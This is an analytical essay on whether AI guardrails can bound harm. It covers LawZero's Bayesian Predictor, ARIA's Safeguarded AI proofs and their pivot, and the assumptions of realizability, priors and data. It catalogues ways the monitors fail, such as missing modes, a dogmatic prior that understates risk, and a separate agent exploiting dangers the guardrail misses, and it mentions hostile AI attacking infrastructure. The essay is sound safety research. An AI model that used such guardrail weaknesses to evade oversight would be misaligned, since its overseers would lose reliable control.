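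For example, suppose a warning light is on, and two theories of what turns it on were equally probable beforehand. According to the switch theory, 100 switches take random positions, and the light comes on if they satisfy a certain list of logical conditions. According to the glitch theory, the light comes on by accident with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. If even one of the 2¹⁰⁰ switch settings satisfies the conditions, the switch theory gives the light a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the theory's posterior probability is practically 1. Otherwise, its posterior probability is 0.

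Even a rough estimate of this posterior would reveal whether the conditions can be satisfied, and deciding that for an arbitrary list of conditions is NP-hard. The data already determine the answer, so only computation is lacking. Treating each switch setting as a separate theory makes the individual products easy to calculate, but finding the one setting among 2¹⁰⁰ that works is then an extreme case of the missing-mode problem.

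Bengio replies that real problems have structure that a network can learn. Hardness results concern the worst cases, and large language models already represent very complicated conditional distributions well enough to be useful. It is therefore reasonable to expect amortised inference to work on many ordinary questions. But a network generalises from theories that resemble one another, so it is most likely to miss a dangerous theory that is unlike the others. Some hard cases also arise in practice. For example, encryption relies on keys being hard to infer from encrypted messages, so a guardrail may have no feasible way to work out what an encrypted part of a program will do.

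In the LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that exact inference is generally intractable, and recommend wide margins and declining to answer when uncertainty is large. This could work well for the encrypted program, since the guardrail can detect that part of the code is unreadable and block the program. A missing mode is harder to handle this way, because leaving out the alarming theory can make the estimate look more certain than it should.

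### What LawZero has built so far

The LawZero paper sets out requirements and theorems for a Predictor but doesn't present a trained one. It lists requirements for preparing the training data without giving a complete algorithm, and it describes efficient approximation of the posterior with calibrated uncertainty as an open problem. The full design doesn't start from an existing language model, but the paper suggests an intermediate experiment in which researchers would train an existing one further with the new objective and data, then see whether its safety and reasoning improve.

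LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the assumptions behind the proposal would benefit from empirical stress-testing. Its probabilities, such as a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, are illustrations, not the output of a working system. LawZero's *Research* page describes experiments on whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activations. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify the altered sentence perfectly, but these results are little evidence of how well a network can approximate a posterior.

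LawZero now has considerably more computing power for such work. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the system at scale. In September, the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to use the money to expand its research team and secure dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

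LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of systems the guardrail could monitor, and reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

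Missing modes, or theories that the guardrail has failed to find, are more worrying when it monitors another company's model. Bengio imagined one network both proposing actions and checking them, and noted that a theory missing from one task would be missing from both. Such a system could still cause harm by accident, but it could not deliberately exploit a theory it lacked. A separately trained agent, however, may have learned about a danger that the guardrail has missed.

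Researchers could test the central claim on a small scale before building a full Predictor. In the bandit problem, they could train networks of different sizes to approximate the posterior over the 1,024 lists, starting some networks with almost no weight on the most alarming lists. Since the exact posterior is available, they could count how often each guardrail's bound falls below the exact bound, and check whether more training reduces that count or only the average error.

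## Can a formal proof give a bound that holds at every stage of the computation?

If a network's training has not yet found the cracked-pipe theory, its risk estimate is 1%, and the estimate rises to 30% only if further training finds the theory. David Dalrymple proposes instead to prove that no plausible theory predicts harm above the threshold, for example with what Bengio calls a "branch-and-bound certificate". This bound starts too high and falls as the computation continues, so a guardrail can stop at any time and still have a sound bound.

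### Branch and bound

Suppose we want an upper bound on x(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.25, at x = 0.5, but a program can't try infinitely many values. If it tries 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the largest result is 0.21, which is too low to be an upper bound. More samples can bring the result closer to 0.25, but never above it.

Interval arithmetic computes bounds from ranges instead of samples. For x between 0 and 1, both x and 1 − x are at most 1, so their product is at most 1. This bound is valid but loose, because x and 1 − x can't both be 1. Splitting the range in half tightens the bound to 0.5. In the left half, x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x is at most 1, and the right half is symmetric.

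| Number of equal pieces | Upper bound on x(1 − x) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.3125 |
| 500 | 0.251 |

For any even number n of pieces, the bound is 0.25 + 1/(2n). It is never below the true maximum, and more computation brings it as close to it as we like.

Branch and bound saves work by splitting only the pieces whose bounds are too high. To prove that x(1 − x) stays below 0.35, the program can start with four quarters. The outer two have bounds of 0.25, so the program doesn't split them. The inner two have bounds of 0.375, so it halves each of them, and the four new pieces all have bounds of 0.3125 or less. All six remaining pieces now have bounds below 0.35, which proves the claim.

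The list of pieces is also a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check without repeating the search. That program checks that the pieces cover the whole range and that each bound is correct. If the search had skipped a piece, the program would find the gap, whereas a network's training errors don't reveal a missing mode.

### Splitting up theories

In the pipe example, the controller could examine one theory at a time and assume, as the worst case, that a single unexamined theory holds all the remaining prior, explains the data perfectly and predicts certain harm. After it examines the sound-pipe theory, the remaining prior is 40%. An unexamined theory with that prior could have a posterior of 0.40/0.76, or 53%, which is above the 1% plausibility line, so the controller reports a risk of 100%. After it examines the worn-pipe theory, the remaining 10% could still give a posterior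 of 17%, so the reported risk stays at 100%. After it examines the cracked-pipe theory, the reported risk falls to 30%, the ideal bound.

If a thousand far-fetched theories shared another 0.1% of the prior, their combined posterior could be at most about 0.2%, so the controller could discard them all without evaluating any.

This becomes much harder with more data. Suppose the sensor gives 100 readings, each with a 60% chance of being quiet. A typical sequence then has a probability of only about 10⁻²⁹ even under the true theory. If the controller assumes that unexamined theories explain the data perfectly, it can discard only those with priors below about 10⁻³¹. To discard more, it needs tighter upper limits on how well any theory in a group could explain the data. Interval arithmetic can supply these limits if the theories differ only in a number, such as the length of a crack. They are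 much harder to find for arbitrary computer programs, because changing one instruction can change everything a program predicts.

So branch and bound is still limited by the hardness of exact inference, but it fails more safely than a network. When a problem is too hard, the bound stays near 100% and the guardrail blocks the action, whereas a network may give an estimate that is wrongly low.

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) limits each proof to one task instead of trying to cover all programs. People and AI systems together write an explicit mathematical model of the part of the world that matters for that task, and human experts audit it. The model allows a set of plausible conditions, and the proof has to show that the probability of harm stays below the limit under all of them. The model assigns probabilities to some uncertainties but gives only a range for others, without probabilities,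 which economists call Knightian uncertainty. One sample specification requires a probability below one in ten thousand that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

### Proofs about chance events

Probabilistic model checking applies the same idea to systems that change at random. Suppose that in each hour under high pressure, a pipe has a 10% chance of bursting and a 40% chance of returning safely to normal. Otherwise it stays under high pressure. After one hour, the pipe has burst with probability 10% and is still under high pressure with probability 50%, so the chance that it ever bursts is between 10% and 60%. The range narrows to 15% to 40% after two hours, 17.5% to 30% after three, and 19.98% to 20.08% after ten, and the exact answer is 20%. A program that only added up the bursts so far would approach 20% from below, but the upper end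 of the range is never below the true probability, even after the first step.

If engineers know only that the hourly chance of a burst is between 5% and 10%, the worst case is still 20%, and they don't have to say how probable each value is.

Real systems have far more than three states. A system with 30 components, each either working or broken, has about a billion possible states, and one with 60 has about 10¹⁸. Engineers call this growth the state explosion problem.

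Another kind of certificate bounds the chance of a burst without following the system hour by hour. It uses Ville's inequality, which also kept the true theory in the credible set. We give every state a nonnegative score, with 1 for a burst, and require that the expected score after an hour is never higher than the current score. The chance of ever reaching a burst is then at most the starting score. In the example, let the score be 0 for a pipe that has returned to normal and v for a pipe under strain. For a pipe under strain, the expected score after an hour is 0.1 + 0.5v, which is no higher than v if v is at least 0.2. A score of 0.25 therefore meets the requirement and proves a bound of 25%, while a score of 0.15 fails.

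When a system has too many states for developers to write down the scores, they can train a neural network to generate them. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, calls these neural certificates promising because checking one is much easier than finding it. Bad scores can make the check fail or the bound loose, but they can't make the bound unsound as long as the checker is correct and covers every state. This is a major advantage over using the network's own estimate of the risk.

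### What verifiers can handle

To check a neural certificate, or a neural network that controls something, the verifier has to bound the network's output over whole ranges of inputs. For example, suppose a network's input x is between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for −x, and the network adds the two outputs. Each unit's output is at most 1, so interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2. If the verifier splits the range at zero, one unit always outputs 0 in each half, and the bound falls to 1, the true maximum.

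If 50 units could each be on or off, splitting on all of them would give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. A verifier can often discard many cases at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units.

In HACMS, a military research programme, formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, held up when expert attackers tried to break into real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. But Ammann notes that the effort needed for proofs has scaled poorly with system size, and that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

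Engineers gave more examples in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson. A computer needed 7.5 hours to prove that one circuit divides double-precision numbers correctly, and chip designers still rely on simulation for larger parts of a design. A proof about ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, covered part of the problem and assumed that the aircraft respond correctly to the system's instructions.

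None of this is close to a proof about a frontier language model. Dalrymple's plan doesn't require one, because the large models would only write the world model and search for proofs. Developers would train a separate network and compress it until a verifier could handle it.

He also describes a way to check one action at a time using a backup controller, which for the pipe might just open a relief valve. Before each action, the verifier has to certify that the backup could very probably still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, which is safe because the previous check covered this situation. Too little computation therefore makes the system less useful without making it more dangerous.

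### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is backing this work with £59 million. The original thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep another AI system within agreed safety limits. One strand of the programme would build the modelling language and proof checker, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results. Dalrymple wanted to show by the end of the programme that an AI system with a proven bound could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. He looked for domains that scientists already understand well and whose outcomes aren't too sensitive to starting conditions.

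His larger hope was that governments and companies would agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition for the machine-learning strand shortly before applications were due to close. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would probably arrive without the funding. ARIA moved the money to the tools. It then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. She argues in her thesis that timely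 international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It is due to end in 2027.

The work completed on physical applications is mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modeled the processes mathematically, and identified promising uses. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects closed in July 2026. On a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites further proposals, on a rolling basis, for security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team of attackers will then test the software. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of the earlier call, and the page lists no AI system running physical infrastructure under a proven bound on harm.

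ARIA changed course before anyone had seriously tried to build such a bound, so the change isn't evidence that one is impossible. But its new domain, software, is easier in an important way, because software follows exact rules that people wrote down, whereas a model of a power grid or a clinical trial is always an approximation.

### Proofs about models and claims about the world

The certificate for the strained pipe proves a bound of 20% on the risk, assuming the hourly chance of a burst is 10%. If that chance is actually 20% and the chance of returning to normal is the same, the proof is still valid but the true risk is 33%.

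Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that every proof about a physical system has this weakness. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that bugs would not cause its landing software to fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

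He also argues that nobody can build adequate models of the threats that matter most. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he says, one would have to simulate the some 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions, and Google took years to produce a 1.4-petabyte map of about a millionth of a human brain. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress in the field.

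Steve Omohundro replied in the comments. He and Max Tegmark wrote the paper that Dickson criticises most, and both also co-wrote Dalrymple's framework paper. Omohundro agrees that nobody can currently compute which DNA sequences are dangerous. He would instead prove the much simpler claim that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences digitally signed by an organisation that has judged them safe. If somebody tampered with the machine, it would delete its keys and stop working. This requires no model of the human body, but the protection depends on how well the signers judge which sequences are safe.

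That seems a good answer for DNA synthesisers and other machines that need only a short list of permitted actions. It is much less helpful for a general-purpose assistant, which has to do things that nobody has approved in advance to be useful.

Omohundro also points out that a proof doesn't require simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a frictionless spring can swing, so there is no need to calculate its path. The score for the strained pipe works in a similar way. Another commenter objects that large neural networks may have no such simple regularities, and Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems so that they can be verified. Tegmark goes further in *Provably Safe AI*, describing a toy network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm as ordinary code, and a verifier then proved that the code adds all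 numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This is encouraging for tasks with an exact definition, but "does not harm people" doesn't have one.

A commenter named Agustin objects that Dickson wrongly treats advocates of Dalrymple's framework as promising a failure rate of zero, when the framework asks for a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson answers that even a 1% chance of producing a bioweapon would be unacceptable when attackers can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%, so he is right that the bound has to be very low.

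He is less convincing when he adds that a guarantee with 50% confidence would probably require almost as detailed a model as one close to 100%. A crude model can give a sound bound if its ranges are wide enough, as in the example of the pipe with an uncertain burst rate. A Bayesian theory of a virus doesn't need to track cells, because it only has to give probabilities for the observations and for harm. The resulting bound is loose, however. For an unfamiliar virus, the plausible range might run from harmless to catastrophic, and the guardrail would then block its production, much as Omohundro's signed list would.

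Using many world models instead of one therefore removes the need for a perfect simulation. But the proof still covers only the models, so the true risk can exceed the bound if every model in the family is wrong.

Attackers make this gap more important. Omohundro's strongest argument for proof is that attackers look for the rare cases that testers missed, while a proof covers every action the model allows. But attackers can look for actions the model leaves out. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can't happen in a model of the chip as perfect digital logic. Omohundro would add the electrical effects to the model, which could stop Rowhammer, but only because somebody had already discovered it.

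He also appeals to Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that any safety property a system has must have a proof. The theorem is about statements that are true in every mathematical structure satisfying a given set of axioms. It doesn't imply that a particular machine satisfies those axioms, and Dickson is asking whether it does.

Specifying harm to everything else in the world is harder still. One commenter imagines a program that sends innocent-looking requests to another server on the internet and triggers a bug that nobody knows about. To rule this out, a proof about the program would have to include the server and everything else the program might affect. Omohundro prefers to verify the servers, chips and power grids, so that a hostile AI can't break them. This would make an attack much harder but wouldn't bound the total probability of harm from an AI system that could also act outside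 the protected infrastructure. He acknowledges that his final design requires all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

Dickson predicted that AI would help much more with finding proofs than with modelling the world, at least until superintelligence arrived. ARIA's decision to stop funding specialised proof-finding systems fits his prediction about proofs. Ammann still hopes AI will help with modelling, but she suggests that in fields such as epidemiology and climate science, verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann lists this among the problems the programme still has to solve.

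The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit, wants to map which guarantees are achievable under explicit assumptions and which are impossible. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. They also plan to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine several systems, and they take cryptography as their example. Cryptographers reduced the security of many schemes to a few assumptions, such as the existence of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and then spent decades trying to break those assumptions. Equally general assumptions about physical harm may be difficult to find, since a world model for a power grid can be wrong in different ways from one for a hospital. RESI has suggested verification, modular architectures and legal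 mechanisms as possible starting points, but has not yet settled its working groups' topics.

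## What must be true of the set of hypotheses?

A proof about a family of world models, or a guardrail that weighs many theories, can understate the risk if all the models or theories are wrong. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case by assuming realizability, which means that the set contains the true theory, τ*, and not just a good approximation of it. The prior on τ* must also be above zero.

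### The case for realizability

Bengio argues that programs of any length cover everything a computer could calculate, and his prior gives each program of L bits some weight, 2⁻ᴸ. Suppose the shortest program that computes a theory ρ's probabilities, or at least approaches them from below, is K bits long. According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, the weighted average over all programs then gives any data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that ρ gives them. If K is 1,000, the natural logarithm of the average's probability is never more than about 693 below that of ρ's, however many observations there are.

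In the 2026 LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues make realizability a formal requirement (3.11). Their theories are causal models, which are programs that specify which variables cause which others, and how. At least one model must be correct, meaning that assuming it would turn the prior into the true probabilities. They argue that natural language, mathematics and code can together express every known scientific model. They also rely on the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

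This is a good reason to expect the set to contain any theory that a person could write down. But known scientific models are approximations, and the requirement is that the set contain an exact one. If a sensor's true signal rate is a number that no program can compute, programs can come as close to it as we like without matching it. This hardly affects predictions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a weighted collection of programs predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, even if the world isn't computable. The same doesn't hold for the harm bound, because theories with nearly the same signal rate can disagree about harm.

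### What a prior over programs costs

Nobody can calculate exactly the probability that this prior assigns to some data. The calculation requires adding the weights of all the programs that would eventually output those data, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify all of them. A computer can estimate the total by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that reproduces the data. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes such a series of increasing estimates, which no finite computation completes.

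As in branch and bound, a computer can get an upper limit by assuming that every unfinished program would fit the data. But some programs run forever without producing output, and the computer can never discard all of them. Because their total weight is positive, the upper limit stays too high however long the computation runs. Developers could avoid this by capping the length and running time of the programs, but the set would then no longer cover every computable theory.

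Mathematics adds a difficulty, because LawZero's Predictor is supposed to assign probabilities to mathematical statements too. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior over such statements therefore contains no correct hypothesis. If it is updated on successive proven theorems, its probabilities can swing wildly instead of settling down.

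The prior also depends on the programming language. Suppose a translator of c bits lets one language run any program written in another. Switching languages then makes a theory at most c bits longer and its prior at most 2ᶜ times smaller. This is tolerable for prediction, because the number of errors changes only by a constant. But in the bound for dependent observations, α has to shrink with the true theory's prior, so if switching languages makes that theory 100 bits longer, α has to be about 10³⁰ times smaller.

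*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad language can do much more damage when a system acts. The paper studies AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a prior of this kind over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward.

Leike and Hutter build what they call a dogmatic prior from an ordinary prior and any computable rule of behaviour. They add a theory in which the world behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. The new prior gives this theory a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the old weights by ε/2, for a small ε. While the agent follows the rule, the added theory and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. If the agent expects a reward above ε from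 following the rule, it never breaks the rule. In one of their examples, the rule predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, and AIXI follows it even though random guessing would do better.

If ε is 1%, every old weight falls to 1/200 of its value, as if each program were about 8 bits longer. So a language can be dogmatic even if no theory needs a much longer program in it.

Given a similar theory about harm, a guardrail that uses the highest plausible harm probability would block every departure from the rule. That could make the system useless but not dangerous. A guardrail that uses the average is riskier because it can underestimate harm. Suppose the added theory assigns zero risk to an untried action, while the old theories put its average risk at 30%. With ε at 1%, the added theory holds about 99% of the weight, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 0.3% until somebody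 tries the action.

LawZero's Predictor estimates an average, and Bengio and colleagues ask for a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favours short descriptions. But how short a description is depends on the language it is written in. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to define a natural choice of language by how easily languages can simulate one another. The attempt failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translator to a reference language doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the reference language.

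### A world that contains the guardrail

A complete theory of the world has to describe the AI system too, since the system is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a fully detailed model would need a self-model as big as the whole system, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head". They concede that a system might hold the right theory in a compact form, such as the true laws of physics and the starting conditions. τ* would then be in the set, but the system couldn't work out what probability τ* gives to the data, so it couldn't calculate the posterior.

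AIXI has a related problem: its theories cover every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a world containing another AIXI is therefore not among those theories, so results that assume realizability don't apply. Real guardrails could face a similar limit. If a guardrail can only run theories that need less computation than the guardrail itself, it cannot exactly simulate an equally large system built by another company.

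A forecast can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately prove it wrong. The same problem could arise with a guardrail. Suppose that raising the pressure in a pipe carries a risk of 8%. If the guardrail publishes a risk of 5% or more, the operators reinforce the pipe, which cuts the risk to 1%. Any number the guardrail publishes will then be wrong, because publishing 5% or more makes the risk 1%, and publishing less than 5% leaves it at 8%.

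The LawZero design treats releasing a prediction as an action that has effects, and the system looks for a number that is still correct after those effects. If none exists, the surrounding software can choose a number with approximately the smallest gap between the predicted and actual risk. In this example, it would choose a figure just under 5%, which understates the actual risk of 8%. An upper bound is easier to find, because 8% is a valid bound whatever the operators do.

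Demski and Garrabrant also describe reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets a theory include agents as powerful as the one using it. The oracle gives random answers where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. This handles self-reference, but agents that use the oracle need unlimited computing power.

### What happens when the true theory is missing

Suppose a machine's sensor gives a signal in 20% of readings, but the set contains only two hypotheses: that the rate is 10% and that it is 35%.

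| | Probability of a signal | Probability of harm from the proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rate theory | 10% | 0.1% |
| High-rate theory | 35% | 10% |
| Truth (not in the set) | 20% | 8% |

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044, for the low-rate theory, and about 0.054 for the high-rate theory. Each reading therefore shifts the log-odds in favour of the low-rate theory by about 0.01 on average. After 100,000 readings, the log-odds average about 980, with a standard deviation of about 200, so almost all the posterior probability is on a theory that is wrong.

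With fewer readings, which wrong theory gets most of the weight depends largely on chance. If the two theories start with equal priors, after 1,000 readings the low-rate theory has more than 99% of the weight about 61% of the time, and the high-rate theory does about 23% of the time. A posterior close to 100% is therefore not evidence that realizability holds.

At the start, the credible set contains both theories, and the guardrail's bound on the risk is 10%, which is above the true 8%. Once the readings exclude the high-rate theory, the bound falls to 0.1%, which is 80 times too low, so more genuine data made the bound worse. Swapping the two harm probabilities would leave the posterior unchanged.

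Bengio and colleagues' convergence result for independent observations still holds if τ* is not in the set, with the nearest theories (those with the smallest divergence from τ*) in its place. Demski and Garrabrant describe a guarantee that does not require a true theory. If a forecaster's loss on each observation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then the posterior average's total loss is never more than ln(1/w) above that of any theory in the set, where w is that theory's prior. With two theories and equal priors, this bound is about 0.69 for any number of observations.

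But the harm bound compares the reported risk with the harm probability under whichever theory eventually becomes the most probable. That probability is the true risk if τ* is in the set, but with the fallback it is the risk under the nearest theory, which is 0.1% in the example. The proof is still valid, but its bound no longer applies to the true risk.

If several theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle on any of them. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%. Each flip moves the log-odds by 0.41 in one direction or the other, with equal probability. Over time the log-odds swing more and more widely, so the posterior keeps switching between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the problems that can arise without realizability, along with miscalibrated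 probabilities, bad estimates of quantities nobody observes, and mistakes about cause and effect. These failures are serious for a guardrail because harm is often unobserved until it is too late, and predicting it requires knowing what the action would cause.

When the set is large, the posterior can fail to converge even on the nearest theory. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017). They fitted regression models that assumed equal noise at every data point. In the simulated data, about half the points had no noise and the rest had more than usual. The set included a simple model that described the underlying relationship well, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated models.

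This can happen because an average of bad theories may predict better than any single theory in the set. In the sensor example, putting 60% of the weight on the low-rate theory and 40% on the high-rate theory gives the correct signal rate of 20%. With only two theories, the posterior eventually moves away from these weights, but a large set can contain many such combinations, and most of the weight may stay on theories that predict poorly on their own.

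Grünwald and van Ommen address this problem by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts as only a fraction of an observation. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data by checking how well individual theories drawn from the posterior predict the next observation, rather than how well the average does. This largely corrected the problem in their simulations.

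The repair would only delay the guardrail's false bound in the sensor example, because the low-rate theory is still the nearest. With α = 10⁻⁸ and equal priors, the average drift excludes the high-rate theory after about 1,900 readings, or about 19,000 with η = 0.1.

### Theories that observation cannot separate

A true theory in the set may also have rivals that predict exactly the same observations. Suppose a plant's records show that a valve is shut in 10% of hours, the pressure spikes in 10%, and both happen in 9%. One theory is that shutting the valve causes spikes, and another is that spikes cause the valve to shut automatically. Both can reproduce these frequencies exactly, so further passive records won't change the odds between them.

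The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about what happens if an operator forces the valve shut. If the valve's closing causes the spikes, the chance of a spike is 90%. If the spikes cause the valve to shut, forcing it shut doesn't affect the pressure, and the chance stays at 10%.

Causal graphs that fit the same observational data form what statisticians call a Markov equivalence class. In the LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example, in which an object's mass in kilograms either determines its mass in pounds or the other way round. (A theory of harm and a theory of recorded harm are likewise inseparable while the records are correct.)

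Suppose the prior favours, by 1,000 to 1, the theory that spikes shut the valve, but the other theory is true. If α is small enough, the credible set keeps both theories, and the guardrail reports 90%. With α at 1%, the set excludes the true theory from the start, and the guardrail reports 10% for ever. The posterior average is about 10.1%, and no amount of passive data or computation would change it, so even a perfectly trained Predictor would give that wrong answer.

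Experiments can separate the two theories. Each time an operator forces the valve shut and a spike follows, the odds that the valve causes the spikes are multiplied by nine, so four spikes in four trials would outweigh the prior. But if spikes are the harm in question, a cautious guardrail would block these trials. Leike and Hutter describe a similar trade-off for AIXI. An agent that explores enough can overcome a bad prior in the long run, but it has to take actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Engineers could instead test a valve on an isolated rig, if they can justify assuming that it behaves like the valve in the plant.

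### Ways to assume less

Bengio suggests including every published theory, which would reduce the problem of missing modes and also let developers assume less. Identifying one of 100 million publications takes only about 27 bits. If a person using a published theory that fits the data would predict harm, the system should too. This guarantee is relative to the best theory people have come up with instead of the true one, but it still assumes that the system interprets each theory correctly and can work out its consequences.

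Most published theories are also incomplete. A paper on corrosion may predict how fast a pipe thins without assigning probabilities to a particular sensor's readings. Bengio and colleagues therefore list bounds based on partial theories as an open problem. They compare such theories to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds would remove the need for a single model that is right about the entire world.

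Partial theories are difficult to weigh because Bayes' rule needs the probability that a theory gives to all the data. If the developers fill the gaps with assumptions, a bad assumption can discredit a good theory. In the sensor example, the high-rate theory was nearly right about the danger, putting it at 10% instead of 8%, but it lost because it was wrong about the signal rate.

LawZero's Predictor works with individual statements instead of complete theories, which makes it practical to compute with partial explanations. But the posterior it is meant to approximate is still defined over complete causal models, and under Requirement 3.11, one of those models must be correct, so the design doesn't weaken the realizability assumption.

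Bengio also wants the prior to favour causal explanations, because they describe what actions would change and so remain useful in new situations. In the LawZero paper, he and his colleagues allow only models in which no cause comes later than its effect. If the plant's records show that the valve always shuts before a spike, this restriction rules out the theory that the spikes shut the valve. But the records would fit just as well with a theory in which a hidden surge first shuts the valve and then causes the spike. On that theory, forcing the valve shut would not make a spike more likely.

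They also require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, which expresses the idea that causal laws don't change over time. This excludes theories in which everything works normally until tomorrow and then follows new laws. The assumption is plausible for the laws of physics, their example, but less secure for the coarser regularities a guardrail would often have to use, such as how operators respond to an alarm. If the prior favours the wrong causal theory and the observations can't distinguish it from the right one, the error remains.

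A more radical option is to make each hypothesis a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed this idea since 2020 under the name infra-Bayesianism. The agent chooses the behaviour whose worst-case expected reward over the set is highest. A hypothesis can therefore describe some features of the world without assigning probabilities to the rest.

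In the sensor example, a hypothesis might be that the signal rate is between 10% and 35%, possibly changing over time, and that the probability of harm is at most 10%. The true signal rate of 20% and true risk of 8% fall within these ranges, although both of the exact theories were wrong. Further readings at a rate of 20% would not count against this hypothesis, so it would not be dropped in favour of one with a risk of 0.1%.

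Kosoy and Appel's approach is meant to guarantee that, if the true environment belongs to one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent will eventually do about as well as it could have ensured against the worst case in that hypothesis. Requiring some hypothesis to contain the true environment is a much weaker condition than requiring the set to include an exact theory. The agent must also be able to learn which hypotheses hold without making an irreversible mistake, which is a demanding condition when the mistakes are catastrophic. The guarantee covers the agent's long-run reward, so a bound on the harm from each action would need its own proof.

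Developers also have to decide how wide to make the sets. If the hypothesis in the example had capped the risk at 5%, it would have been false. A hypothesis that allowed any risk from 0% to 100% could not be false, but a guardrail relying on it would block every action.

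## What must be true of the data?

Wrong data can make a guardrail unreliable even if its set of hypotheses contains the true one. Errors in the records of harm are especially dangerous because an AI system usually can't observe harm directly and relies on sensor readings, log entries or people's reports.

### When the record of harm fails

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares a theory about harm with a theory about recorded harm. Suppose a plant keeps an injury log. According to the harm theory, the log shows an injury when somebody has been injured. According to the record theory, it shows whatever the recording equipment registers. The two theories agree about everything else, so as long as the log is accurate, they give every entry the same probability, and the odds between them remain the prior odds.

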